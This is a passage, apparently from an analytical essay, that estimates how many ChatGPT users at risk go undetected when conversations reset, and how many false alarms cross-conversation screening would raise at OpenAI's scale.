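The second group matters most for detecting risk over time, but OpenAI's figure largely leaves it out, because a person whose danger shows only across several ordinary questions has given no explicit indicator. If the 1.05 million were instead only the 30% whom single-conversation screening catches, 3.5 million people would be at risk, and resets would hide about 340,000 of them. This estimate differs from the 100,000 only because it interprets the 0.15% differently.

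With this many users, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. A system that caught 62% of 1.05 million people would flag about 650,000 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 699 million users, it would add about 700,000 false alarms, and slightly more than half of its alarms would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in its October 2025 post and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.
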